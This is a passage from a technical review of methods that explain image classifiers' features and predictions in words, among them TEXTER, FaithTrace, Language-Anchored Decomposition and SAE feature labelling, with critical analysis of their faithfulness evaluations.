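Sammani and Deligiannis go in the opposite direction, mapping text into the classifier's feature space. Each class has a name and a weight vector in the classifier's head, so an ImageNet classifier provides 1,000 pairs of text and vector. They encode a sentence such as "an image of a tench" with a text encoder trained without images, then train a small network to map the encoding to the tench weight vector. Training takes about ten seconds. The network can then map any phrase into the feature space, where the cosine similarity between the phrase and an image's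 features measures how well they match.

A thousand examples are very few for learning how language relates to features. To measure how well the network generalises, Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 classes and tested it on pictures from the other 100, with all 1,000 classes as possible answers. With the predicted weights, a ResNet-50 ranked the right class first for 33% of the pictures, compared with 13% for the previous best method. BEiT-L, a large transformer, ranked the right class first for only 11%, but among the first five for 52%.

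One of Sammani and Deligiannis's findings is hard to interpret. For a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, the concept that best matched BEiT-L's features was "10 legs". They suggest that the fins appear in several of the transformer's patches and resemble legs. But a poor translation of "10 legs" into BEiT-L's space would produce the same result, and the low accuracy on unseen classes makes this explanation at least as likely.

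The method can also write whole sentences. GPT-2, an older language model, proposes next words, and the method steers it towards those whose translation is close to the image's features. After producing several sentences, the method keeps the one that CLIP scores as the best match for the photograph. The classifier is not used in this last step, which favours a good caption over a faithful explanation.

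### Translating the parts of a transformer

Both maps translate the features of a whole image. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) translate parts of them. A transformer's final vector is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from its components, such as individual attention heads. Each component gets its own linear map $f_i$, and training minimises

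$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\ E(x)\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i^{\top} f_i - I\big\|.$$

The first term makes the sum of the translated parts close to CLIP's vector. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, so whatever dominates a component in the classifier's space still dominates it after translation.

To test this, they described each component of DeiT, a vision transformer, by the ten ImageNet classes that best captured how its output varied. They did this once with the classifier's own head and once through CLIP, and counted the classes that appeared in both lists:

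| Map into CLIP's space | Share of matching classes |
|---|---|
| One map for all components | 8% |
| A separate map for each component | 15.5% |
| Separate maps, kept close to rotations | 18.5% |

Ten classes picked at random from 1,000 would produce a match 1% of the time, so even the single map preserves some information. The count is also strict, because a closely related class counts as a miss. Still, a map that works well for complete vectors can translate their parts badly. This supports TEXTER's intermediate step of using a concept image, which gives the aligner a complete feature vector.

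### The concept bank

CLIP can only score phrases that someone supplies. For each prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues assemble a concept bank of 130 phrases from two sources:

- GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, receives the name of the predicted class and writes 100 phrases that could apply to many pictures of that class.
- Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, receives the class name and the photograph and writes 30 phrases about what the photograph shows.

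Both models generate about ten phrases at a time and are given the earlier ones to avoid repetition. Each phrase should be one to three words long and omit the class name, because "it looks like a goldfish" would not explain why an image was classified as a goldfish. The phrases should cover surroundings as well as parts of the object, so that the method can report when a classifier relies on the background. The lemur example in the instructions includes both "long tail" and "trees".

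Because both models are given the predicted class, nearly every phrase in the bank sounds like a reason for the prediction. Even a phrase drawn at random would look sensible, so a sensible explanation is no evidence that the method works. Neither model is given any information about how the classifier reached its prediction. If the classifier relied on a photographer's watermark, nothing would prompt GPT-3.5 to mention one, and Qwen might leave it out because the instructions ask for features that help identify the class.

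Moayeri and colleagues translated class vectors into words without a bank. They passed the head's weight vector for each class through the aligner and had GPT-2 generate a single word for it. For three classifiers, people judged 92% to 95% of these words relevant to pictures of the class. But this is an easy case compared with explaining one prediction, which requires finer distinctions. A class vector should resemble its class name, and people could judge even a very general word relevant.

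### Scoring the phrases

TEXTER computes the cosine similarity between each phrase and the aligned features of the concept image, and returns the phrases with the highest scores. Text-To-Concept does the same with the features of the original photograph.

An invented CLIP space with three dimensions, for whiskers, softness and furniture, illustrates the difference. The aligned features are (2, 3, 6) for a photograph of a cat on a sofa and (6, 3, 2) for its concept image. Both vectors have length 7 and all the phrase vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity between either image and a phrase is their dot product divided by 7.

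| Phrase | Vector | Similarity to photograph | Similarity to concept image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "whisker spots" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| "soft fur" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| "cushions" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| "wooden armrest" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.86 | 0.29 |

The photograph best matches "cushions", while the concept image best matches "whisker spots". "Cushions" still comes second for the concept image, ahead of "soft fur", because cushions are soft too. TEXTER usually reports three phrases and has no minimum score, so "cushions" would appear in the explanation even though its similarity is only about half that of the first phrase. Printing the scores next to the phrases would make this gap visible.

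The effect of the concept image is clearest when a picture contains several objects. Yamauchi and colleagues gave classifiers new heads that can assign several labels to a picture, and merged the phrase banks of all the predicted classes. For the label "person" on one picture, Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". Text-To-Concept compares the same whole-image features with the same phrases whichever label it is explaining, so it cannot give different reasons for "person" and "car". With a bank written only for "person", it would probably have returned more plausible phrases, but it would have been no more faithful.

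### Naming units one at a time

TEXTER translates its six units together, so readers cannot tell which unit a phrase belongs to. The alternative is to name each unit separately and report the names of those that contributed most. Readers could then see, for example, that the "whiskers" unit added 3 points to the logit and the "pointed ears" unit added 2. But a name describes what a unit responds to across many images, which may not be what activated it in the image being explained.

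Early methods named neurons by comparing them with concepts that people had labelled in special datasets. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) instead uses CLIP to match the images that strongly activate a neuron to phrases from a list. It needs no aligner, because the images connect the neuron to the words. Newer methods show such images to a multimodal language model, which can write a description instead of choosing one from a list.

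In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compared ways of putting SAE features into words. They trained SAEs on the class tokens of image encoders for synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1 some images that activated it, usually alongside others that did not, and asked for a label. GPT-4.1 then received only the label and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and had to decide which images the label applied to. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen images that activated the feature) and recall (the share of activating images that were chosen).

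More examples helped on every dataset. Going from one example to 24 raised F1 from 48% to 61% on faces, from 64% to 68% on tissue and from 63% to 70% on satellite images. The best choice of contrasting images differed:

| Contrasting images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random inactive images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Real images chosen for similarity | 58.6–59.7% | 63.4–64.1% | 61.7–61.8% |
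| Generated images without the concept | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated images worked best for faces, where a generator can remove a pair of glasses without changing the rest of the image. For a satellite image of open water, it is much less clear what the image should show once the water is removed.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Meissen and colleagues give 50% as the level of random guessing, but always answering "yes" would score 67%, because each feature is active in half the images. Precision is more informative here, since always answering "yes" gives only 50%. With random contrasting images, precision was between 70% and 72%, so the labels predict the features' activity, but with many errors. The features themselves may account for some of these errors. When the team used directions trained to detect known facial attributes, the generated labels reached an F1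 of 85% to 88%, and the true attribute names reached 88%.

The study also warns against relying on the images that activate a feature most strongly, which is the usual choice in this field. On tissue samples, these images gave an F1 of 64%, compared with 70% for images drawn from a wider range. One feature for pale staining was most active on empty slides, which are pale but don't show what the feature normally detects.

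### Steering a unit and asking what appears

Highly active images also share more than the feature, so a language model may label a feature for branches "bird" if most of its images show birds in trees. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by starting with a blank white image:

1. Feed the blank image to the image encoder of a vision-language model.
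2. At a chosen layer, add the decoder direction $d_k$ of one SAE feature to the vector at every position, $h'_p = h_p + \alpha d_k$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
3. Let the rest of the encoder process the changed vectors.
4. Ask the language model attached to the encoder to describe the element that the image highlights.

They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. For comparison, they also had each model describe the five images with the highest activity, and they tried a hybrid that steers the feature while the model looks at those five images. In one of their tests, an image generator draws pictures from the description. If the description is right, the feature should be more active on these pictures than on random ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often it was, where 0.5 is chance:

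| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five most active images, active areas highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone is clearly worse than showing images, but it adds information that the images lack. Descriptions from the images tended to score better when they agreed with those from steering, so agreement between the two can help identify reliable descriptions.

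Ferrando and colleagues looked for the bias towards animals in the 300 features where the two methods differed most in how well the description matched the active image areas. For InternVL3, the descriptions from highlighted images named an animal for 125 features that steering had described as background. With the hybrid, the number was still 117. These counts show that the bias exists, but not how common it is, because of how they chose the 300 features.

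An ordinary image classifier has no language model attached, so steering would first require connecting its features to one. That connection could introduce the same kinds of error as the aligner.

### How to recognise a failed translation

If a bank lacks the right phrase, the method returns the best of the wrong ones. FaithTrace gives a rough idea of how often this happens, because it looks for the phrase that would raise the class score fastest. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, all 130 phrases would have lowered the score for 0.7% to 4.2% of images, depending on the classifier. The right phrase is probably missing more often than that, since a bank without it can still contain one that raises the score a little.

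Other phrases describe things that no photograph can show. For a picture of a bee eater, a colourful bird, the older methods returned phrases such as "distinctive chirping sound". GPT-3.5 had included a sound in a list of visual features, and CLIP presumably scored it highly because captions about chirping accompany pictures of birds. A reader can spot this error, and a filter could remove such phrases from the bank. Phrases like "pair bonding behavior", which TEXTER gave for another bee eater prediction, are harder to judge because the viewer has to infer the bond from seeing two birds side by side.

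Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder is often insensitive to negation, so "no whiskers" may score much like "whiskers". Most of the aligned classifiers recognised colours better than CLIP did, although that test used only 11 plain swatches. Colours were also the least reliable attributes in their larger test, so explanations like "pink plumage" need more checking than those that name a body part.

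The aligner may also fail on pictures unlike its training images, such as X-rays or the concept images themselves. To check a picture, one can run it through CLIP's image encoder and compare the result with the aligned features. If the two vectors are much less similar than they are for ordinary ImageNet photographs, there is little reason to trust the words. The check only detects a bad fit, so it would miss the aquarium problem, where the aligner predicts CLIP's vector correctly by relying on a correlation.

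The language model that writes a description can also include things that aren't there. According to the supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, the largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight when given a blank image with no steering. The two smaller models correctly described a blank space. Steering in random directions is a useful control. In a sample of 1,000 features, it produced descriptions that scored 0.44 on the image-generation test, about chance level, while steering with real features scored 0.69.

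Yamauchi and colleagues recommend treating uniformly low similarities, or a ranking that changes easily, as a sign that the bank is inadequate. They give no threshold, and a fixed one would probably work poorly, because in the steering experiments the average CLIP similarity between a description and the images that activate the feature was 0.193 for the best method and 0.179 for descriptions of random directions. It would be better to score phrases written for unrelated classes against the same concept image. The translation has failed if "steering wheel" scores about as high for a cat as "whisker spots".

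## Choosing words by their effect on the class score

Text-To-Concept and TEXTER both pick their phrases by similarity in CLIP's embedding space. For a photograph of a brambling, a finch with an orange breast, they returned phrases such as "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". The lower part of the picture does show seeds, but the phrases would suit many other birds. FaithTrace returned "orange mottled plumage".

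TEXTER uses the class weights to select its six units, but it does not use the class score when it compares the concept image with the phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues designed FaithTrace to use the class score in this last step. FaithTrace still uses CLIP to connect words with features, but it ranks each phrase by how fast the class logit would rise if the features moved towards that phrase.

### From similarity to a directional score

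Let $u = Wz + b$ be the aligner's output for the feature vector $z$, and let $\hat u$ be the same vector scaled to length 1. Let $\hat t$ be CLIP's vector for a phrase, also with length 1. FaithTrace computes the directional score in four steps:

1. Compute the similarity $s = \hat u \cdot \hat t$, as Text-To-Concept does.
2. Compute the gradient $v = \partial s / \partial z$, the direction in the classifier's feature space in which the similarity rises fastest.
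3. Scale this direction to length 1, $\hat v = v / \|v\|$.
4. Take the dot product with the gradient of the class logit, $D = \nabla g_c(z) \cdot \hat v$.

For a small step $\epsilon$, the logit changes by about $\epsilon D$. The step is the same for all phrases, so it does not affect their order. FaithTrace returns the phrases with the largest positive scores.

Because the aligner is linear with an offset, the gradient in step 2 has a closed form. The similarity is the fraction $(\hat t \cdot u)/\|u\|$. Its numerator has the gradient $\hat t$ with respect to $u$, and its denominator has the gradient $\hat u$. The quotient rule therefore gives $(\hat t - s\,\hat u)/\|u\|$, and the chain rule carries this back through the aligner:

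$$v = W^{\top}\,\frac{\hat t - s\,\hat u}{\|u\|}.$$

The term $s\,\hat u$ is the part of the phrase's vector that points the same way as the image's vector. It drops out because cosine similarity does not depend on length, so lengthening the image's vector would not increase its similarity to the phrase's.

The procedure uses every entry of the feature vector and involves no SAE or synthetic picture. The result therefore cannot depend on how many neurons someone chose to keep or on the random seed of an SAE, but it still depends on the aligner and the bank of 130 phrases.

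### Equal similarity, opposite effect

Suppose the feature space and CLIP's space both have two dimensions and the aligner leaves vectors unchanged. The image's feature vector is (1, 0), and the class's weights are (2, 0.5).

| Phrase vector | Similarity to image | After removing the image's direction | Scaled to length 1 | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
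| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | (0, −0.8) | (0, −1) | −0.5 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | (0, 0.28) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

Text-To-Concept gives the first two phrases the same similarity of 0.6, so it cannot rank one above the other. FaithTrace distinguishes them because moving the features towards the first raises the logit, while moving them towards the second lowers it.

The example also shows a weakness: the first feature's weight of 2 doesn't affect any score in the table, even though that feature contributes the whole logit, which is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 without the constant. The third phrase describes the first feature almost perfectly but scores no higher than the first phrase, because the calculation removes what the phrase shares with the image and then scales the small remainder up to unit length. Both phrases' scores come from the second feature, which is zero in this image.

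In real feature spaces, many entries are active at once, so a phrase such as "whiskers" can raise one active entry relative to the others. Evidence that is present can therefore still get a high score. But if the aligner has no offset, the direction $v$ is always perpendicular to the image's own feature vector. The score then measures how the logit would respond to a different mixture of features, not how much the existing mixture contributed.

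### What remains of the photograph

With a linear head, the gradient of the logit is the weight vector $w_c$, whatever the image. The length $\|u\|$ cancels when the direction is scaled, so the score becomes

$$D = w_c \cdot \frac{W^{\top}(\hat t - s\,\hat u)}{\|W^{\top}(\hat t - s\,\hat u)\|}.$$

The photograph enters only through $s\,\hat u$, which affects both the direction and its scaling. Removing this part matters a great deal in two dimensions, where only one direction is left, but usually much less in CLIP's space. At a similarity of 0.2, which is typical for CLIP, removing it turns the phrase's vector by only about 12 degrees, though multiplying by $W^{\top}$ can enlarge or reduce the difference. FaithTrace should therefore rank the same phrases similarly for different photographs of one class. Yamauchi and colleagues do not report how much the ranking varies.

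Without the term $s\,\hat u$, no photograph would be needed. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) took this approach two years earlier in *TextCAVs*. They train one linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's and another back, and require vectors that pass through both to return close to where they started. They map a phrase into the classifier's space and take its dot product with the gradient of the class logit. When the features feed directly into a linear head, this requires only the phrase and the weights. In practice, they compute the gradient with an input of zeros instead of an image.

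In their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the leading phrases for "albatross" were "gannet", "seagull" and "sea eagle", and "mp3 player" came first for "cellphone". The ranking measures what would raise the logit, and these phrases are sensible by that measure, but few photographs of an albatross also contain a gannet. The ranking does change with the classifier. Nicolson and colleagues trained one chest X-ray classifier on ordinary data and another on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a tube, pacemaker or similar device. Among the 50 leading sentences for "collapsed lung", 13 mentioned such devices for the first classifier and 44 for the second.

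Measuring a logit's slope along the direction of a concept goes back to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which used example pictures instead of text. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst would collect striped and random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) objects that such scores measure how much the output changes, not the actual contribution to the prediction. This objection also applies to FaithTrace.

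FaithTrace can therefore give a high rank to a phrase for something the photograph does not show, such as the forked tail of the swallow behind the leaves. The bank only partly limits this problem, because GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the 130 phrases without seeing the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues do not report how often one of these phrases ranks first. Using only the 30 phrases that Qwen writes from the photograph would exclude most absent objects, but also any evidence that Qwen misses.

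Another remedy is to measure how much a concept contributes to the class score, rather than how sensitive the score is to it. *Best of both worlds* (2021) does this by combining concept directions with integrated gradients. One of its baselines is the image's own feature vector with the concept removed, so the result reflects how much of the concept the image contains. FaithTrace could not simply add this step, because its directions are perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to the image's features. It would need a direction that keeps what the phrase and the image have in common.

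### Two technical reasons for caution

FaithTrace's direction may differ from the direction in which features change when the named thing appears in a picture. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for directions that come from linear classifiers. A classifier that detects a concept also uses features that cancel out unrelated signals. Suppose the first of two features is the concept plus a distracting signal, and the second is the distracting signal alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the concept appears, only the first feature changes, so the features move in the direction (1, 0).

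The difference can reverse the sign of a score. With class weights of (1, 2), adding the concept raises the logit by 1, while a step of length 1 along the detector's direction changes it by (1 − 2)/√2 = −0.71. Pahde and colleagues tested how well detectors' directions match the real change in activations, using images into which they had inserted known concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. In every convolutional layer of one network, the average difference in activations between images with and without the concept matched the real change better than the detectors' directions did.

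They did not test directions derived from text. But the aligner has the same structure as the detector in the example, because it is a regression that predicts CLIP's vector from the classifier's features, and FaithTrace follows its gradient. The synthetic pictures that Yamauchi and colleagues made with MACO suggest the direction is right in at least some cases, because "sandy-colored plumage" produced sandy feathers. A stronger test would add an object to real photographs and compare the resulting shift in the features with $\hat v$.

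The other reason is that adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits of an image by the same amount. This changes the directional scores but leaves the prediction and all the probabilities unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, adding (0, −1) to all weights turns (2, 0.5) into (2, −0.5) and swaps the scores of the first two phrases. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, tends to remove such a shared vector, so the effect may be slight in practice. Using the margin over the runner-up instead of the logit would avoid the problem.

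### Language-Anchored Decomposition

Akash and colleagues start from a different family of methods, which break a classifier's activations down into a small number of parts. The usual tool is non-negative matrix factorisation. Its input is a matrix $A$ of activations with one column per channel of the network. Each row belongs to one image or, in some methods, to one position within an image. The method looks for two matrices without negative entries whose product is close to $A$:

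$$A \approx U V^{\top}.$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in the feature space, and the matching column of $U$ gives how strongly that direction is present in each row. The directions have no names, so a person has to look at examples and guess what each one means.

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) supplies the names before the factorisation. For each class, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. Filters remove the class name, generic words and near-duplicates.
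2. LAD makes 49 copies of each training image, each with a thin red circle at a different point of a 7 × 7 grid.
3. CLIP compares every copy with every phrase, which gives a map of where each phrase fits best.
4. These maps replace $U$ as a fixed matrix $S$, and LAD learns only the directions:

$$\min_{V \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \big\|A - S V^{\top}\big\|^2.$$

The red circle comes from *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), which found that drawing one on an image steers CLIP towards the region inside it and works better than boxes, arrows and other markers. The circle can also trigger unwanted biases in the model.

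In an idealised case, the map for "pointy ears" is 1 at the ears and 0 elsewhere, and the map for "green eyes" is 1 only at the eyes. If a channel has an activation of 3 at the ears and 0 at the eyes, LAD gives it the value 3 in the direction for "pointy ears" and 0 in the direction for "green eyes". A phrase's direction therefore shows which channels are active in the regions that CLIP matches to the phrase.

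To explain a new image, LAD keeps the same directions and calculates, without using CLIP, how much of each is needed at every position to rebuild the activations. The CLIP scores of the 25 phrases are fairly uniform before fitting, while the recalculated amounts differ widely. Akash and colleagues take this as evidence that LAD keeps only concepts causally aligned with the decision. But LAD calculates the amounts without using the head, so their spread shows only which directions help to rebuild the activations.

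As with SAEs, a good reconstruction of the activations can still change the network's decision. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) reports this for CRAFT, an earlier factorisation method. A ResNet-34 recognised only 40% of the train pictures it had previously classified correctly when its activations were replaced with CRAFT's reconstructions. FACE therefore adds a second term to the loss, which penalises differences between the class probabilities before and after reconstruction. LAD has no such term, but its reconstructions preserved practically every prediction in the main experiments.

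### The insertion and deletion results

The tests rank the 25 concepts by importance. The deletion test removes them from the reconstruction one after another, starting with the most important. The insertion test starts from a blank representation and adds them in the same order. Bhusal and colleagues define the scores as

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{r}(\text{acc}_0 - \text{acc}_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac1r\int_0^r \text{acc}_k\,dk,$$

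where $r$ is the number of concepts and $\text{acc}_k$ is the accuracy after $k$ steps. Higher is better for both. With 25 concepts, the best possible deletion score is 25/26, or 0.962. An insertion score cannot exceed 0.980 when the blank representation always gives the wrong class. The scores of Akash and colleagues on convolutional networks fit these limits, so they probably used the same formulas. A deletion score can then be converted into the average number of removals that a prediction survives.

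The main experiment used a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. The last column is a conversion of the published deletion scores, and assumes that all predictions are correct at the start and do not recover once lost:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Removals survived, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.5 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 4.0 |
| ICE, an older factorisation method | 0.907 | 0.545 | 10.8 |
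| LAD with learned instead of fixed maps | 0.942 | 0.507 | 11.8 |

LAD's insertion score is so close to the highest possible score that the first concept alone must have restored at least 82% of the predictions. This may not be difficult, because all these methods learn their directions from images of a single class, and the head may respond to even one direction as it would to a typical member of that class. Most of the apparent benefit of larger vocabularies also comes from a rise in the highest possible score. LAD's insertion score rises from 0.941 with ten concepts to 0.992 with 100, while the maximum rises from 0.950 to 0.995.

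FACE scores higher on deletion, as expected from a method that trains on the classifier's output. It also led on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, with 0.919 against LAD's 0.880. Results on four other ImageNet networks were mixed. FACE led clearly on a ResNeXt-50 (0.961 against 0.867), while LAD led clearly on the small MobileNetV3 (0.946 against 0.781).

The last row of the table is the main evidence for the language anchor. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn the maps instead of fixing them to CLIP's, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Fixing the maps clearly helps, but the comparison does not show that their meaning is responsible. CRAFT and FACE reach high deletion scores without using language. A better control would fix the maps to those of unrelated phrases, such as "steering wheel" and "brick wall" for cats. If the score stayed near 0.9, the benefit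 would come from fixing the maps rather than from the right words.

The two tests also provide no evidence that the names are accurate. They add and remove learned directions, so swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after fitting would not change any score. The evidence for the names is CLIP's maps and pictures of where each concept is active. In several photographs of electric guitars, for example, "maple neck" was active on the neck each time, while FACE's leading part moved between regions. This is encouraging, but Akash and colleagues did not measure across classes how often a concept is active on the part it names.

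### A share of the reconstruction

For a single image, LAD reports each concept with a percentage. If $\hat S_k$ lists the amounts of concept $k$ at all positions and $V_k$ is its direction, the percentage is

$$\hat c_k = \frac{\|\hat S_k\|\,\|V_k\|}{\sum_j \|\hat S_j\|\,\|V_j\|}.$$

This formula does not include the class weights. It measures how large a concept is in the rebuilt activations, and its value would be the same for every class the head could predict.

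*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* warns against treating a concept's share of the reconstruction as its importance. Grass may be essential to describing how a network responds to a photograph of a St Bernard, but not to recognising the dog. Suppose grass has a size of 6 in the reconstruction and adds nothing to the logit, while a white muzzle has a size of 2 and adds 3. LAD would report 75% for the grass and 25% for the muzzle, although only the muzzle raised the logit.

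When a linear head reads averaged features, a concept's contribution to the logit is its average amount over all positions times $w_c \cdot V_k$, the same calculation as for an SAE feature. *CRAFT* (2022) also measures importance at the output, by perturbing the amount of each concept and recording how much the class score varies.

### Medical images and transformers

Akash and colleagues also tried LAD on photographs of the retina. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with a balanced accuracy of 0.755 over five classes, and a medical version of CLIP supplied the maps. On the four disease classes, all methods reached the maximum insertion score of 0.980. LAD had the best deletion score, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. By the same conversion as before, a prediction survived about 0.2 removals with LAD and 2.6 with FACE. Akash and colleagues attribute LAD's lead to these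 diseases being visible in small, well-defined areas. In one case, "drusen-like structures" was active on the yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration.

Skin lesions were harder. LAD again had the best deletion score, but it was only 0.418, so predictions stayed the same through about 14 of the 25 removals. Most concepts were active along the edge of the lesion or on the surrounding skin. "Irregular shape", for instance, was active in a ring around a mole but not in its pigmented centre. Removing such concepts leaves the texture inside the lesion intact, and the classifier seems to rely on that texture.

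The supplement includes a case study of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the same 500 ImageNet classes. LAD decomposed the patch vectors of the second-to-last layer, and the rest of the network processed the reconstruction. Accuracy and insertion were both 0.98, but deletion was 0.02. The head takes the class token as input. LAD leaves this token unchanged, and it already contains information from the whole image from earlier layers, so the prediction hardly depends on changes to the patches this late in the network.

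The deletion score undermines Akash and colleagues' conclusion, based on the high insertion score, that LAD reconstructs the transformer's representation well. If the prediction stays correct with nearly all concepts removed, it is already correct before the insertion test adds any, and a random set of directions would score about as well.

The maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" was active on the rock and water around a crocodile. Maps for colours and textures were better, and "yellow peel" highlighted the banana. Akash and colleagues present this as a negative result and suggest a version that works on the class token. FaithTrace avoids the problem because it works directly on the feature vector that the classification head takes as input, but it cannot show where in the image the evidence is.

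## Testing whether the words are faithful

Of the five published comparisons between these methods, Text-To-Concept wins one, TEXTER wins two, and FaithTrace wins the only two that included it. In every comparison except a test that covers up parts of the image, the winning method chose its phrases using a quantity close to the one the test measures. Besides that test, the most useful evidence is how Text-To-Concept and TEXTER compare on FaithTrace's measures, which neither of them optimises.

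All the comparisons include a baseline called Random, which draws phrases at random from the same bank as the other methods. Random's phrases also sound sensible, so a method has to beat Random to show that its way of choosing phrases helps.

### Similarity to the photograph and to the concept image

Sammani and Deligiannis measured how well an explanation matches the input image, and Yamauchi and colleagues repeated this test for TEXTER. They put each explanation's three phrases into a sentence such as "a photo of goldfish showing ..." and computed the CLIP-Score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the sentence and the photograph. They did this for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then replaced each one with TEXTER's concept image and scored the explanations again.

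| Classifier | Photograph: Random | Photograph: Text-To-Concept | Photograph: TEXTER | Concept image: Random | Concept image: Text-To-Concept | Concept image: TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.3043 | 0.3135 | 0.3077 | 0.2295 | 0.2275 | 0.2333 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3079 | 0.3174 | 0.3108 | 0.2306 | 0.2309 | 0.2376 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.3066 | 0.3178 | 0.3098 | 0.2321 | 0.2328 | 0.2430 |
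| ViT | 0.3080 | 0.3143 | 0.3113 | 0.2262 | 0.2256 | 0.2315 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.3081 | 0.3184 | 0.3098 | 0.2260 | 0.2243 | 0.2337 |

The scores lie close together, partly because the sentence includes the class name whichever method supplied the phrases.

Text-To-Concept comes first on the photographs for every classifier. Yamauchi and colleagues expected this, because Text-To-Concept looks for phrases that describe the whole photograph. A good caption would also score well. The CLIP-Score does not involve the classifier, so the same phrases would get the same score if someone replaced the ResNet-50 with a classifier that recognised goldfish by a photographer's watermark.

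On the concept images, TEXTER scores highest for all five classifiers, and Text-To-Concept scores slightly below Random for three of them. TEXTER's lead was wider on 100 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that often show several objects. For the ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.2271 there, Text-To-Concept 0.2073 and Random 0.2050. But TEXTER made the concept images and chose its phrases to match them, so it would probably have scored highest even if the images had nothing to do with the predictions. The result is evidence of faithfulness only if the concept images show what the classifier used, and the agreement test described earlier is weak evidence that they do.

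Yamauchi and colleagues also had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw a picture from each explanation, and compared the classifier's features for this picture with its features for the concept image. For the ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, the similarity was 0.64 for TEXTER, 0.60 for Text-To-Concept and 0.59 for Random. This test at least involves the classifier, but the concept image it uses as a reference is still TEXTER's own. Real photographs that strongly activate the six selected units would be a less circular reference, because TEXTER never matches its phrases to those photographs.

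The two sets of CLIP-Scores provide some evidence about the aligner, which both methods use to choose phrases. The CLIP-Score uses CLIP's own image encoder instead, so TEXTER's lead on the concept images suggests that the aligner and CLIP represent these synthetic images in roughly the same way. This was uncertain because the aligner was trained only on photographs.

### Covering and uncovering regions

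To test the effect on the prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues used CLIPSeg, a model that scores how well each part of an image fits a phrase. In the insertion test, they started from a blank image and gradually added the highest-scoring parts of the photograph. In the deletion test, they started from the full photograph and gradually removed those parts. They recorded the class score as the image changed and computed the area under the resulting curve. If a phrase names important evidence, the area should be large for insertion and small for deletion.

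| Classifier | Insertion: Random | Insertion: Text-To-Concept | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: Random | Deletion: Text-To-Concept | Deletion: TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
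| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.293 |

Across five classifiers and two tests, TEXTER does best in all ten comparisons, while Text-To-Concept beats Random in only five (two of the differences are too small to show in the table). This is the best published evidence for TEXTER, because the score uses neither the aligner nor the concept image.

This test may show less than it seems to, though. Yamauchi and colleagues ran it on PASCAL VOC, merging the phrase banks of all the classes predicted for an image, so Text-To-Concept can explain "person" with "steering wheel". CLIPSeg then finds part of the car, and removing that part should do little to the score for "person". TEXTER could do better just by naming parts of the right object, without identifying which part mattered. Using the class name as the explanation would be a useful control. CLIPSeg would then mark the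 whole person, and the word "person" would probably do well despite explaining nothing. The supplement includes neither this control nor results with a separate bank for each class.

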